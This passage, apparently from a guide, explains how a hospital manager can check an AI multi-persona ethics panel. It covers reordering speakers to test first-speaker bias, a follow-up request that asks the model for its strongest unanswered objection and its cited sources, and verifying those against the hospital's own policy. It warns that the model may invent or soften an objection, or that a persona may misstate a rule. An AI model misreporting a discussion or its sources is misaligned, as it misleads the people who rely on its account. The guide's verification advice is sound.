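For the third check, the manager could let the care ethicist speak first instead of the consequentialist. *When Order Matters* (2026) is about first-speaker bias in debates where agents take turns. A single changed verdict could be due to chance, as it could when the manager replaces a member. With only a few runs, the manager will therefore learn more by comparing the reasons than by counting the verdicts.

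The last two checks are easier if the manager saves the whole discussion and then sends one more request:

Illustration 6, a request after the panel has finished:

> Don't change the recommendation. Quote the strongest objection that it doesn't answer, and say who made it. Then list every study, law and hospital policy that the panel mentioned, with enough detail for me to find each one. Mark any that you aren't sure exist.

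The manager should look for the objection in the saved discussion, because the model may invent or soften it. The list of sources is also only a starting point. If the hospital lawyer persona said that the manager must report within 24 hours, the manager needs to read the rule in the hospital's own policy, because even a real policy may differ from what the persona claimed.

Doing all six checks could take more time than the panel saved. At the end of a night shift, the manager should probably do just two of them, writing down a judgement first and verifying any claim that would change it, since neither requires running the panel again.
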